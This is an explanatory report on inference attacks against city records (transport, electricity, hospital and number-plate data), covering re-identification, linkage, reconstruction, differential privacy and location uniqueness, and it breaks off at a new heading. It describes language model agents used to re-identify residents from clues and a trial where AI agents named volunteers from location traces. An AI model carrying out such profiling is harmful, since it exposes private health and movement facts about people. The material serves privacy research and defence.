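# Inference attacks on city-wide data: how AI systems profile citizens from transport, energy, health and camera records

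## City records and the kinds of inference they allow

An inference attack uses the information in a dataset to work out something about a person that the dataset does not include. The term comes from computer security, where "attacker" means anyone who draws the inference, whether a thief, a company or a police officer acting within the law. Cities and their contractors record journeys to charge fares, electricity use to send bills, hospital stays to pay hospitals, and passing cars to investigate crime. They reuse or share much of this data for planning and research, usually after removing names or combining individual records into totals. Neither step reliably stops an attacker from working out a person's routine, traits or name.

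The records have also become much more complete. Kitchin (2016), in *The ethics of smart cities and urban science*, contrasts older travel surveys, which sampled a few residents for a short period, with ticket gates and cameras that amount to "a continual survey of every traveller".

### What one row looks like

Suppose a woman called Ana, aged 52, lives alone in a city of a million people. She teaches evening classes, and three mornings a week she goes to hospital for dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood when the kidneys fail. In one week she might leave rows like these:

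| Record | One row |
|---|---|
| Fare card | Card 80417, tap in, Mill Lane, Monday 2 March 2026, 06:41 |
| Electricity meter | Meter 55203, 2 March, 06:00 to 06:30, 0.31 kWh |
| Hospital | Patient 9K2T, female, 50 to 54, district 14, 2 March, kidney failure, dialysis |
| Number-plate camera | Plate number, grey hatchback, Ring Road camera 12, Saturday 7 March, 10:15 |

Her name appears nowhere, although the plate is as good as a name to anyone who can consult the vehicle register.

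London's fare system logs the place, date and time whenever a passenger uses a bank card to travel, according to *Contactless payment*, a privacy notice from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. Rail passengers tap at both ends of a trip, and bus passengers tap only when they board. If a rail passenger forgets a tap, TfL infers the missing station from that person's other journeys. TfL normally keeps journeys tied to the card number for 13 months, and journeys on Oyster, its own prepaid card, for eight to nine weeks. It has lengthened both periods for now because of a cyber incident in September 2024. Vehicle location records contain only a vehicle, a position and a time, but they accumulate much faster because a satellite tracker can report throughout a trip. Records from a bus describe the service, while those from a hire car show where a particular person went that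 day.

A half-hourly electricity meter sends the household's energy supplier 48 readings a day, or 17,520 a year. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, set the rules for sharing these readings in its *Decision on the statutory consultation on proposals to modify electricity supply licence* (2022). Households that get a smart meter or choose a new contract under these rules send half-hourly readings by default and can opt to send daily readings instead, but nothing less frequent. Households with older arrangements send daily readings unless they opt in to more. SmartestEnergy's *Half-hourly metering milestone* (2026) reports that more than 8.4 million meters were on half-hourly settlement, the system that charges suppliers for what their customers use in each half-hour, in May 2026. That is over a quarter of Britain's meters, and the industry expects to move the rest by May 2027.

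Hospital rows are rarer but contain much more detail. ECHILD's guide for researchers, *Hospital Episode Statistics*, explains that one row in England covers a period of care under a single consultant, so a patient whose care passes between three consultants in one stay has three rows. Each row can hold up to 20 diagnoses and 24 procedures, according to UK LLC's *Understanding the HESAPC dataset*. HSCIC, the health service's information centre, also lists age group, gender, ethnicity, admission and discharge dates, and the area where the patient lives. Hospitals send these rows to a national warehouse as claims for payment, and regional health boards use them to pay for the care. UK LLC's *NHS England hospital datasets* describes how NHS England takes a copy every month for other uses and attaches a coded person identifier to each row. In countries where insurance funds health care, the insurer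 holds the equivalent rows.

Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) cameras record every vehicle that passes, whether or not the police are looking for it. *National ANPR Service* (2025), a data protection assessment by the British police, describes a network of some 12,000 camera sets and 1,900 mobile cameras that sends in over 100 million reads a day. Kitchin (2016) gave a figure of 30 million a day. Each read holds the plate number, a close-up of the plate, a wider picture of the vehicle, the time and the place, and the police keep it for a year. Private companies and councils also hold some ANPR data, as the College of Policing reminds investigators.

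American police forces often buy the same service from a company. According to Flock Safety's *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* (2026), its cameras record a car's plate, make, model, colour and features such as bike racks, and the data is deleted after seven days by default. The police in Raleigh, North Carolina, keep theirs for 30 days, according to City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. Flock says that its cameras do not use face recognition and that it did not design them to track individuals. The claim about faces describes the software, but whether the cameras are used to track individuals depends on who searches the data, because a dated list of where one plate has been is also a record of the driver's travel.

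A face sighting has the same structure as a plate read, with a numerical description of the face in place of the plate number. Several British police forces, New York and Chicago were already running face recognition on street cameras when Kitchin wrote. Ana can avoid plate readers by leaving her car at home, but street cameras can still record her face.

### Pseudonymised, aggregate and joined

Holders share these rows in one of three forms. In pseudonymised data, a code replaces each person's name, but her rows stay linked to one another. TfL gives train companies and academic partners journey data in this form. Kitchin objects that the code persists, so whoever holds the file can follow the same person across time and place without knowing her name. TfL has not always used the term carefully. In an older notice, *Oyster card*, it calls journeys "anonymised" once their link to the card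 is cut, but in its contactless notice it calls the same step "pseudonymised". European data protection law generally still treats pseudonymised data as personal, as the survey *Collecting, Processing and Secondary Using Personal and (Pseudo)Anonymized Data in Smart Cities* (2023) points out.

An aggregate is a count or total over many people, such as riders per station per hour. The minimum number of people is often unsettled. Ofgem's meter rules require suppliers to anonymise and aggregate data used for forecasting as early as practicable. When Ofgem consulted on these rules, one respondent cited University College London research that put the minimum at nine households, but Ofgem chose not to set a number.

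Joined records combine what different sources hold about the same person. When TfL pursues a fare dodger, it can draw on journey history, station cameras, inspectors' body-worn video, credit reference agencies, the electoral roll and the police, according to TfL's *Revenue protection, penalty fares and prosecutions*. TfL applies different rules to the same journey data in planning work, where it undertakes not to combine journeys with camera footage.

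"Aggregated" can describe either totals across many people or joined records about one person, and Kitchin's paper uses both senses. In a table of privacy harms taken from the legal scholar Daniel Solove, aggregation means "the combination of various pieces of data about a person". Two pages later, it is a way of making data anonymous. The 2023 survey describes "data aggregators" that trade in individual profiles, while New Energy World means national totals when it reports that Britain's half-hourly meter data "will be aggregated and published". A contract that lets a vendor share "aggregated data" could therefore be read as allowing it to share either totals or individual profiles.

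### Five attacks on one resident

Re-identification means linking a record that carries no name to a real person. A colleague of Ana's knows that she boarded at Mill Lane at about 06:40 on two particular Mondays. If only one card code in a shared file matches both trips, that code is Ana's, and the colleague can now see all her other trips in the file. The colleague's prior knowledge is called auxiliary information.

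*Digital Infrastructure Policies for Data Security and Privacy in Smart Cities* (De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues, 2022) works through the same attack on a ten-row hospital table. The hospital deletes names and social security numbers and passes the rest to a private firm that runs the city's traffic sensors and has access to the civil registry. If only one woman in the registry has the birth date and postcode shown in a hospital row, the firm can link that row to her name, Janet, and learn that her latest diagnosis was depression.

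Linkage means finding that two records with different codes, or in different datasets, belong to the same person. For example, Ana loses her fare card in June and buys another. The old code stops appearing in the records, and the next morning a new one appears on the same trip at the same hour, so the two can be linked. Someone could also match her card code to her patient code, because her taps at the hospital stop line up with treatment dates. These links don't reveal Ana's name, but if any one of the linked records is later tied to her name, the others are too.

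Attribute inference means working out a trait that the data do not record from facts that they do. The fare file contains no medical information, but it shows a passenger who reaches the hospital stop early every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and leaves about five hours later, so dialysis is a good guess. A similar inference works on tables that record the trait but hide which row belongs to whom. In their hospital table, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues make birth dates and postcodes less precise until at least three patients match each description. All three women born in October 1970 had flu, so anyone who knows that a woman in the table was born that month learns her diagnosis without finding her row.

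Membership inference means working out whether a person's data went into a published aggregate or a trained model. Suppose a hospital publishes the average weekly travel pattern of 20 patients in a dialysis trial. Someone who knows Ana's travel habits can test whether the average is closer to them than chance would explain. If it is, she is probably a dialysis patient. If the average covered all the city's tram riders, the same finding would show only that she takes the tram, so the harm depends on what the group has in common. The attack works on trained models because they tend to fit their training examples better than new ones.

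Reconstruction means rebuilding individual records from published aggregates. A clinic reports that Ana's neighbourhood has three dialysis patients, one of them a woman. Their mean age is 60, the median is 58 and the youngest is 52. The men's mean age is 64. The three ages must add up to 180, so the missing one is 70. The men's ages must add up to 128, so the men are 58 and 70 and the woman is 52. The clinic published only summaries, but anyone can use them to work out each patient's age and sex. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to results, is the main mathematical defence against this attack and against membership inference.

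### Who the attacker may be

Eckhoff and Wagner, in *Privacy in the Smart City*, sort attackers by role: service providers that collect the data, involved parties such as device makers and software developers, and third parties outside the system. They also sort the data by how the attacker got it, which may be through eavesdropping, reuse of data gathered for another purpose, publication or a leak. Four people who might be interested in Ana fit this scheme, and they know very different things.

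A data buyer can compare a pseudonymised travel file with names, home addresses and purchases for a large part of the population, though any one profile may be out of date or wrong. Kitchin cites a 2014 survey that counted 212 American data brokers and 58 companies that tracked mobile phone locations. Only a minority of each group offered an opt-out.

A contractor works inside the city's own systems, and its auxiliary information is whatever other data the city has given it, such as the civil registry in the sensor firm's case. Outside companies run most of TfL's ticketing back office. Private suppliers also provide the software and storage for Britain's number-plate network, though according to the police assessment they do not process the data in it themselves. This division of duties protects drivers only as far as access controls enforce it.

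A police analyst starts with more information than anyone else, including names, addresses, vehicles and the time and place of a crime, and can ask other organisations for their records. TfL considers each police request separately. On the number-plate camera network, officers must give a reason for every enquiry, and most can search back only 90 days. An analyst can also search by place and time to find everyone who was there, which brings in people no one suspected.

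An outsider with a public file has the least data and the fewest constraints. This may be a journalist, a former partner or the colleague from Mill Lane, who combines the published rows with whatever they have seen or found online. No audit log records what they do. Their chances also improve over time because, according to the 2023 survey, a file that is hard to re-identify today may be re-identified once someone publishes another that matches it.

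### Three sorts of AI system

A classifier sorts records into categories chosen in advance. Its builders collect examples with known answers, such as meter readings from households that reported in a survey whether anyone was out of work, and adjust the model until its outputs match those answers. Given a new household's readings, the model returns a score for each category. Classifiers are well suited to attribute inference and many membership attacks. Training one requires labelled examples, and a classifier trained in one city may do badly in another.

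An embedding model turns a record into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called an embedding, that software can compare with others. Its builders train it on pairs of records so that two photographs of one face, or two weeks of one person's journeys, get similar embeddings, while records of different people get dissimilar ones. The model can then handle people who were not in its training data. To find someone's new fare card, an attacker computes the embedding of their old card's records and looks for the nearest match among the city's cards. Modern face recognition works this way, and the method is well suited to linking records in general.

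A language model agent is a text-generating model connected to tools such as web search, databases and a code interpreter. The attacker gives it a goal in ordinary words, and the model issues queries in a loop, reading each result before issuing the next, until it has an answer or reaches its usage limit. It can do the part of re-identification that used to need a patient person, turning clues such as "teaches evening classes, lives near Mill Lane" into search terms, collecting candidates and checking each against the remaining clues. It needs no training set for the task and can work from free text as well as tables. It can also identify the wrong person and explain the choice fluently.

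### How to read the scores

Researchers often grade an attack by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the attack gives a random member of the target group a higher score than a random non-member, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Precision and recall apply once the attacker picks a cut-off and flags everyone who scores above it. Precision is the share of flagged people who are in the target group, and recall is the share of the target group that is flagged. Raising the cut-off usually improves precision but lowers recall.

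AUC takes no account of how common the targets are, and precision depends on it heavily. Let π be the share of targets in the population, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of everyone else whom the system wrongly flags. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When targets are rare (π is tiny), even a small false-positive rate f can produce far more false alerts than true ones, because it applies to nearly the whole population. If a system catches almost all its targets, most of its alerts are false once there are fewer targets than false alarms. The standard example is searching a street crowd for a few wanted faces. An excellent AUC does not prevent this, and passers-by bear the consequences of the errors.

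The same arithmetic is less reassuring when an attacker doesn't care which residents are identified. Someone who wants names to sell can set the cut-off very high and discard every doubtful match. If the attack correctly identifies one resident in a hundred and makes no guess about the rest, its recall is 1% and its AUC may be barely above chance, but in Ana's city it has still identified ten thousand people.

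## What can be proved about totals and added noise

An AUC measures how well an attack guesses, but some attacks on published totals use only arithmetic that anyone can check. Mathematicians have proved conditions under which these attacks must succeed. The main defence is to add random noise, and proofs of the protection it gives hold against any attacker, whatever its computing power or AI system. The amount of protection depends on how many results the city publishes and on exactly what the noise has to hide.

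### Subtraction

Suppose the network operator reports that the 30 homes on Ana's street used 14.20 kWh between 06:00 and 06:30 on 2 March. Every home except Ana's has joined a charity's energy-saving scheme, and the charity reports that its 29 members used 13.89 kWh in the same half-hour. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that Ana's home used 0.31 kWh, even though both totals cover far more than the nine households that one respondent suggested to Ofgem as a minimum.

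*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the same attack on a medical database. An analyst asks how many people in it carry the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X carry it, and the difference reveals Mr X's status. The database's operator could check each request against earlier ones and refuse any that would complete such a pair, but Dwork and Roth warn that a refusal can itself reveal the answer and that the check can require an infeasible amount of computation. Nobody could have done this check on Ana's street, because neither publisher saw the other's data.

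Some attackers are themselves counted in the total. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018), in ACM Queue, give the example of a block with two residents whose average age is 35. Either resident can double the average and subtract their own age to get the other's. According to *Two Is Not Enough* (Buescher, Boukoros and colleagues, 2017), Britain's Energy Networks Association, an industry body, concluded that a total over two smart meters protects customers well enough. But such a total gives neither household any protection from the other, and Buescher and colleagues found that even totals over 20 households revealed a lot.

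### Solving for the whole table

If a clinic reports that it has three patients, the youngest aged 20, with a median age of 30 and a mean of 40, an attacker can work out that they are 20, 30 and 70. The same arithmetic exposed the dialysis patients in Ana's neighbourhood. If the clinic withholds the youngest age, 31 sets of ages fit the remaining figures, from 0, 30 and 90 to 30, 30 and 60. The attacker can't tell which set is right, but can be certain that exactly one patient is 60 or over, because this is true of all 31.

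*Generate-then-Verify* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general attack. The software lists claims of the form "exactly m people in this table fit this description". For each claim, an integer programming solver, which looks for whole numbers that satisfy a set of constraints, searches for a table that matches every published figure but contradicts the claim. If no such table exists, the claim is true. When a proven claim has m equal to 1, the attacker has singled out a real person without rebuilding the rest of the table. Desfontaines, in *Research highlights*, describes a looser method for cases where nothing is certain. The attacker rebuilds the table many times and trusts the records that keep appearing.

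Garfinkel and his co-authors reconstructed the residents of a made-up block of seven people from its published table, which followed a common rule and withheld any figure based on one or two people. The table showed that three residents were male, with a median age of 30 and a mean of 44. Those two ages alone cut the possible sets of ages for the three males from 317,750 to 30. The researchers then turned the full table into a logic problem with 6,755 yes-or-no variables. A free solver took about two seconds on a 2013 laptop to find the only solution. Withholding the line on males and one other line left eight possible solutions, but four of the seven residents appeared in all eight.

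### Why slightly wrong totals are not enough

The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that an attacker can rebuild nearly all of a dataset if its publisher answers enough questions about it too accurately. Rounding the totals or altering them a little may therefore not be enough to stop these attacks.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a hospital has a file of n patients. An attacker already knows enough to tell the patients apart and wants to learn one yes-or-no fact about each, such as whether they have diabetes. The hospital answers questions of the form "how many patients who fit this description have diabetes?", and each answer may be off by up to E patients. The attacker asks about every possible group of patients, then looks for any list of yeses and noes that fits all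 the answers to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true list fits.

Any list that fits the hospital's answers is wrong about at most 4E patients. A list with more errors would either miss more than 2E diabetics or wrongly label more than 2E patients as diabetic. One of the questions asked how many diabetics there were among exactly those patients, and there the list's count would differ from the true count by more than 2E. But if a list fits, its count and the true count are both within E of the hospital's answer, so they differ by at most 2E. If the answers are off by up to 5% of the number of patients, the attacker therefore gets at least 80% of the patients right.

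This version needs 2ⁿ questions, which is more than a million for 20 patients. Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical because it needs only a fixed multiple of n random questions, but the answers must be more accurate. The attacker lets each patient's entry be any number from 0 to 1 and finds entries that fit the answers by linear programming, a fast standard method for satisfying many linear constraints at once. Rounding each entry to 0 or 1 then gives the list. The limit on the number of mistakes grows with E², so the attack works when E is well below √n. So "enough" questions means roughly in proportion to the number of people, and "too accurately" means with an error well below √n. The value of √n is 100 for a file of 10,000 patients and 1,000 for a city of a million, which is 0.1% of the population.

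These conditions are easier to meet than they look. Counts by combinations of a few attributes, as in many official tables, can take the place of random questions, and the practical attack works even if only three quarters of the answers are accurate. A single table of residents by district is much safer, because each person appears in only one cell.

The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare traits, because it judges a rebuilt list by the number of mistakes. If three patients in 1,000 are on dialysis, a list that marks nobody has only three mistakes, but an attacker learns nothing from it. An error above √n does not make a release safe either. A hospital could answer every question from a random half of its files and scale up the result. Nobody could then rebuild the whole file, because half of it was never used, but the answers could expose everyone in the half that was. Cohen and colleagues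 add that membership inference can still succeed when the errors are well above √n.

### Differential privacy

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith approached the problem from the other end. Instead of listing attacks that a release should resist, they limited how much any one record could affect the release. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and produces a result with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and every set S of possible results,

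Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ can swap places, so the rule works in both directions. Whatever the city publishes, it would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing if one unit had been missing. "Almost" means within a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1 and 148 when ε is 5. The rule doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so it holds for a colleague at Mill Lane or a data broker, and it will still hold when new files are published. A looser version adds a small allowance, δ, for the rule to fail. Dwork and Roth warn that a δ of around one over the number of records is very dangerous, because a publisher could then release a few people's complete records and still satisfy this version.

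The randomness is unavoidable. If a procedure without randomness gives different answers on two datasets, and the first dataset is changed into the second one record at a time, the answer must change at some step. An attacker who knows all the other records at that step can use the answer to tell which of the two versions of the changed record is in the data.

Social scientists were already using randomness this way in surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Suppose an interviewer asks passengers whether they have dodged a fare. Each passenger tosses a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A fare dodger says yes with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A yes doesn't prove that a passenger dodged a fare, but if a share y of passengers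 says yes, the share of dodgers is about 2y − 1/2.

### How much noise a total needs

A city that holds the true records can add the noise after counting, which reduces accuracy much less. The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity of the result, written Δ, which is the most that one unit can change it. One person can change a count of people by at most 1. For an electricity total, the sensitivity is the most that any household could use. If a home could draw 10 kWh in half an hour, the noise must be large enough to hide 10 kWh, even though Ana used 0.31 kWh.

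The standard choice is Laplace noise, whose density peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The density at x is e^(−|x|/b) / (2b), where b is the scale. The noise has an average size of b and a standard deviation of about 1.4b, and the chance that its size exceeds t times b is e^(−t). Setting b = Δ/ε makes the result ε-differentially private, because taking out one unit moves the centre of the distribution by at most Δ, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε.

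For a count of people at ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 1, and the published figure is within 3 of the true count 19 times in 20. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the city, so large counts lose almost no relative accuracy.

When a city publishes several figures at once, the sensitivity is the total change that one unit can make across all of them. If every resident falls into exactly one cell, as in a count by home district, the sensitivity is still 1, however many districts there are. Dwork and Roth calculate that in a national count of 10,000 first names at ε = 1, there is a 95% probability that every figure is within about 12 of the true count. But if one person can appear in m of the counts, the sensitivity is m, and each count needs m times as much noise.

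### Repeated releases and later processing

Suppose a city publishes the same station count every day for a year, with fresh noise of scale 1 each time. Anyone can average the 365 figures. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so rounding the average to the nearest whole number almost certainly gives the true count.

Under the composition rule, the ε of a series of releases is at most the sum of their separate values. The daily count, released with an ε of 1 each day, therefore has a total of up to 365 over a year, at which the guarantee is worthless. To keep the year's total at 1, the city would have to give each day an ε of 1/365 and use noise of scale 365. Analysts can prove a tighter bound if they accept a small δ, but the total still grows with every release.

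Composition holds even when publishers don't know about each other, so it covers the two totals from Ana's street. If the operator and the charity each added noise at ε = 1, nobody on the street could have a total privacy loss above ε = 2. With a sensitivity of 10 kWh, the noise in the difference between the two totals would have a standard deviation of 20 kWh, enough to hide Ana's 0.31 kWh. The noise would also hide the street's total of 14.20 kWh, so the operator would have to publish totals for much larger areas.

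Once a noisy result is published, nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing it, as long as they don't go back to the original records. They can round it, set negative counts to zero, compare it with other files or train a model on it. Because of this property, which Dwork and Roth call immunity to post-processing, better AI doesn't erode the guarantee. Bad software still can. Dwork and Roth cite work by Mironov showing that the way computers round fractions can make a noisy result possible under one dataset and impossible under its neighbour, so an attacker who sees such a result knows which of the two produced it.

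### The limit on a membership guess

The definition puts a ceiling on membership inference. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that Ana is in a dataset or not, and then sees the published result. Let p be the probability of that result if she is in and q the probability if she isn't. By Bayes' rule, the attacker should now believe that she is in with probability p/(p + q). Differential privacy requires that p is at most e^ε × q, so that belief can't exceed

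e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

*Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) derives the same limit for trained models. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the limit for any starting belief, including even odds. Under this limit, seeing the result can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε.

| ε | Highest possible belief, starting from 50% | Highest possible belief, starting from 1% |
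|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60.0% |

At ε = 0.1 the attacker can learn almost nothing, while at ε = 5 the guarantee allows near certainty. The attacker's starting belief matters as much as ε. Someone with no particular reason to think that Ana is in a trial of dialysis patients stays doubtful at ε = 1, but someone who has seen her at the hospital starts with a much stronger suspicion. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that the guarantee also limits how far the attacker's belief can fall. At ε = 1 an attacker who starts at 50% can't fall below 26.9%, so the result can't rule Ana out.

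These limits apply to the strongest attacker, who may know every record except Ana's. Real attackers usually know less. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) analyses an attacker who knows a pool of candidates but not which half of them are in the dataset. It constructs a procedure that fails differential privacy at every ε but still limits this weaker attacker to a success rate of two thirds. This helps explain why a large ε often weakens attacks in practice. However, a city that relies on a large ε is assuming that attackers know little, and they can learn more from auxiliary information.

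### One visit, one day or one week

The definition applies to datasets that differ in "one unit", and the publisher chooses the unit. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Guépin and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual options for location counts: a single visit, everything one person does in a day, or that person's whole record.

If a city publishes the number of people in each zone for each hour of one week, a resident who is in one zone each hour adds one to each of 24 counts a day, or 168 over the week. At ε = 1, the noise therefore needs a scale of 1 to protect one visit, 24 to protect one person's day and 168 to protect their whole week. The last two columns give the range in which the published figure would fall 19 times in 20.

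| Unit protected at ε = 1 | Noise scale | Standard deviation | True count of 40 | True count of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visit | 1 | 1.4 | 37 to 43 | 9,997 to 10,003 |
| One person's day | 24 | 34 | −32 to 112 | 9,928 to 10,072 |
| One person's week | 168 | 238 | −463 to 543 | 9,497 to 10,503 |

When the whole week is protected, the city can still publish the busy zone's count, since an error of 5% is tolerable for most planning. The count of 40 becomes unusable, because the noise is larger than the count itself about 79% of the time and the published figure is negative about 39% of the time. The noise therefore does the most damage in quiet zones at quiet hours, where people also most need its protection because a single traveller is easiest to pick out.

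A guarantee of ε for one visit is a guarantee of only 168ε for 168 visits. If ε = 1 for each visit, the limit on a membership guess across all 168 is indistinguishable from 100%, which is how Guan and colleagues could still detect participants in counts with visit-level noise at ε = 1. For Ana, the visit-level guarantee covers a single hour in the hospital's zone. A treatment that spans five hourly counts has a guarantee of only 5ε, which at ε = 1 already allows near certainty about one Monday morning. Her three treatments in a week have a guarantee of only 15ε.

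A city can add less noise if it publishes less. If it releases only the five weekday morning peaks, each person appears in at most five counts, so protecting the whole week takes noise of scale 5. The count of 40 would then usually come out between 25 and 55. If planners need only the name of the busiest hour in a zone, the city can add noise of scale 1 to each hourly count, keep all the counts secret and name the hour with the highest noisy count. Dwork and Roth prove that this satisfies ε = 1 however many counts one person appears in, because the city releases only the name of the hour. The saving disappears if anyone publishes the noisy counts as well.

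### Learning about people who were never in the data

Dwork and Roth illustrate a limit of differential privacy with a study finding that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that Mr X smokes may now raise his premiums. A higher premium harms him, but the study would have reached the same finding without his data, and he may not have taken part. By their definition, the study does not violate his privacy. Differential privacy limits the extra risk from including a person's own data, but it does not protect against harm that follows from facts about people in general.

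A stricter rule, under which nobody could learn anything new about anyone, would forbid statistics. Dwork and Roth give the example of an analyst who believes that everyone has two left feet, and whose beliefs about every person alive would change after reading any honest survey. Encryption can meet the stricter rule because the eavesdropper and the intended reader are different people, whereas an analyst reading published statistics may also be the attacker.

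The gap matters for city data. Suppose a health agency studies thousands of volunteers under a strict privacy budget and publishes a finding that passengers with a travel pattern like Ana's are nearly always on dialysis. Ana took no part, but anyone who holds her fare records can now apply the finding to her. Adding enough noise to the study to prevent this would also have destroyed the finding. Similarly, if a company uses differential privacy to train a classifier that recognises unemployment from meter readings, the training protects the households whose readings were used, but the classifier works just as well on everyone else's readings.

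## How unique people are in large datasets, and how well two datasets can be matched

Noise protects totals, but cities and their contractors also share pseudonymised data. An attacker who knows a few places that Ana has been can search this data for a code that was at all of them. Studies usually find that, in most cases, only one code fits. Fewer researchers have tested whether an attacker with real, error-prone information finds the right code, and those attacks succeed much less often.

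### Four points

In 2013 the privacy researcher Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues published a study of 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location to the nearest antenna and the nearest hour. To measure uniqueness, the researchers picked a few points at random from one person's record, each point being a place and an hour, and counted how many records in the file contained all of them. A person was unique if only their own record did. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people.

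Other phone datasets have given lower figures. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points single out nearly 75% of people in Shenzhen, and that this share levels off at about 80% as more points are added. Wang, Gao and colleagues found in *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* (2018) that five points single out just over 75% of 2.16 million phone users in Shanghai.

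The test favours the attacker because its points come from the file itself, so they are always correct, and the target is always in the file. In a real attack, a colleague who remembers seeing Ana at Mill Lane may have the wrong Monday, and Ana may have paid with a different card.

### Making the data coarser

An obvious defence is to publish vaguer records, with a district instead of a stop or a morning instead of an hour. De Montjoye's team tried this at many levels of detail and found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. If a publisher makes the data r times coarser, then approximately

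uniqueness after = uniqueness before × r^(−1/10)

Data made ten times coarser keep about 79% of their uniqueness, and halving uniqueness requires making them 1,024 (2¹⁰) times coarser. A city could do this by recording the day instead of the hour and replacing each antenna's area with one 43 times as large, but few planners would find the result useful.

The rule also works on data it was not fitted to. When Wang and his co-authors made the time slots in the Shanghai file eight times longer, from 30 minutes to four hours, uniqueness fell by 20%, compared with 19% under the formula. When they made the map squares 16 times larger in area, from 250 metres to 1 km wide, uniqueness fell by 26%, compared with 24% under the formula.

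### Bigger crowds

A larger dataset should hide people better, because each extra person might match someone already in it. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) measured this effect in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using samples of different sizes from three months of phone records covering a million people. With three known points, the share of people who were unique fell from 98% in a sample of 100,000 to 93% in the full million. In the full dataset, it was 69% with two points and 98% with four.

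They had no larger file, so they built a simulation. Each simulated person gets ten neighbouring antennas and a number of records. The software draws each record's hour from the usual weekly pattern of phone use, and its place from a distribution in which a few favourite locations account for most of the activity. The simulated curves closely matched the measured ones up to a million people. For 60 million people, simulated four-point uniqueness was 93%.

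That figure is a model's estimate, and the model seems to overestimate slightly. It gives about 99% for 20 million people, but the researchers had measured 98% among one million, and uniqueness can only fall as a dataset grows. They also varied the model's inputs to allow for phone users in other countries behaving differently. Across 63 versions with 20 million people, four-point uniqueness averaged 88%, with a low of 43%.

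Their other result relies less on the model. They proved that the curve of uniqueness against file size is convex, meaning that uniqueness falls ever more slowly as the file grows, so it never drops below a straight line that continues the curve's current slope. Between 900,000 and a million people, four-point uniqueness was falling by about 1.3 percentage points per extra million people. Extending that line to 60 million people gives a minimum of 22%. With five points, the minimum is 87%. The proof assumes that people move independently of one another, which isn't true of couples or school classes, though the researchers consider the effect negligible in a large file.

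### The credit-card dispute

De Montjoye and others ran the same kind of test in 2015 on the card payments of more than a million shoppers, and four purchases again singled out about 90% of them. The health-data specialist Khaled El Emam and his colleagues objected that the shoppers were only a sample. Someone unique in the sample may match one of the millions of customers outside it, so an attacker who finds a matching record can't be sure it belongs to the target. El Emam's group estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in the whole population of some 22 million.

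Their method supposes that everyone in the population is either unique or has exactly one double. If a sample of n people comes from a population of N, a person's double turns up in the sample with probability n/N. The doubles visible in the sample are therefore a known fraction of all the doubles there are. If u is the uniqueness in the sample, then

uniqueness in the population = 1 − (N/n) × (1 − u)

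Farzanehfar and his co-authors replied by testing the formula on their own phone data. With two known points, 86% of a sample of 200,000 people were unique. For the full million, the formula gives 1 − 5 × 0.14, or 30%, but about 70% were actually unique.

The formula underestimates uniqueness because it extends a straight line from 100% in a tiny file through the measured value, while the real curve flattens and so lies above that line. Farzanehfar and colleagues proved that El Emam's method always returns the lowest value that any population could have. Their own 22% is also a lower bound, but a tighter one because its line starts from the slope at a million people. El Emam was right that uniqueness in a sample overstates uniqueness in the population, but his 1% was a worst case for the attacker, not a likely value.

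### Unique is not the same as named

Being unique in a dataset, even one that covers an entire country, does not reveal a person's name. To identify someone, an attacker also needs correct data points, a target who is in the dataset, and a source that links those points to a name. De Montjoye's team measured uniqueness in 2013 and did not try to identify anyone, but later writers have blurred this distinction. The review *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes the study as showing that mobility data can "de-identify users with an accuracy of 95%".

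Farzanehfar and his co-authors nearly make the same mistake when they compare their 22% lower bound with the 5% re-identification risk that a United Nations data centre accepts. The two numbers are comparable only if an attacker has four correct data points on everyone.

The legal argument for measuring uniqueness is stronger. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a file is not anonymous if anyone can single out a person's record in it or link that record to another, even if the file contains no names. Uniqueness directly measures how many records can be singled out. It also shows how far an attacker could get with perfect information, but whether an attacker can put a name to a record depends on what information they can find. In a trial reported in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026), AI agents searched the open web and correctly named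 18 of 43 volunteers from location traces simulated around their real homes and workplaces.

### Forecasting from small tests

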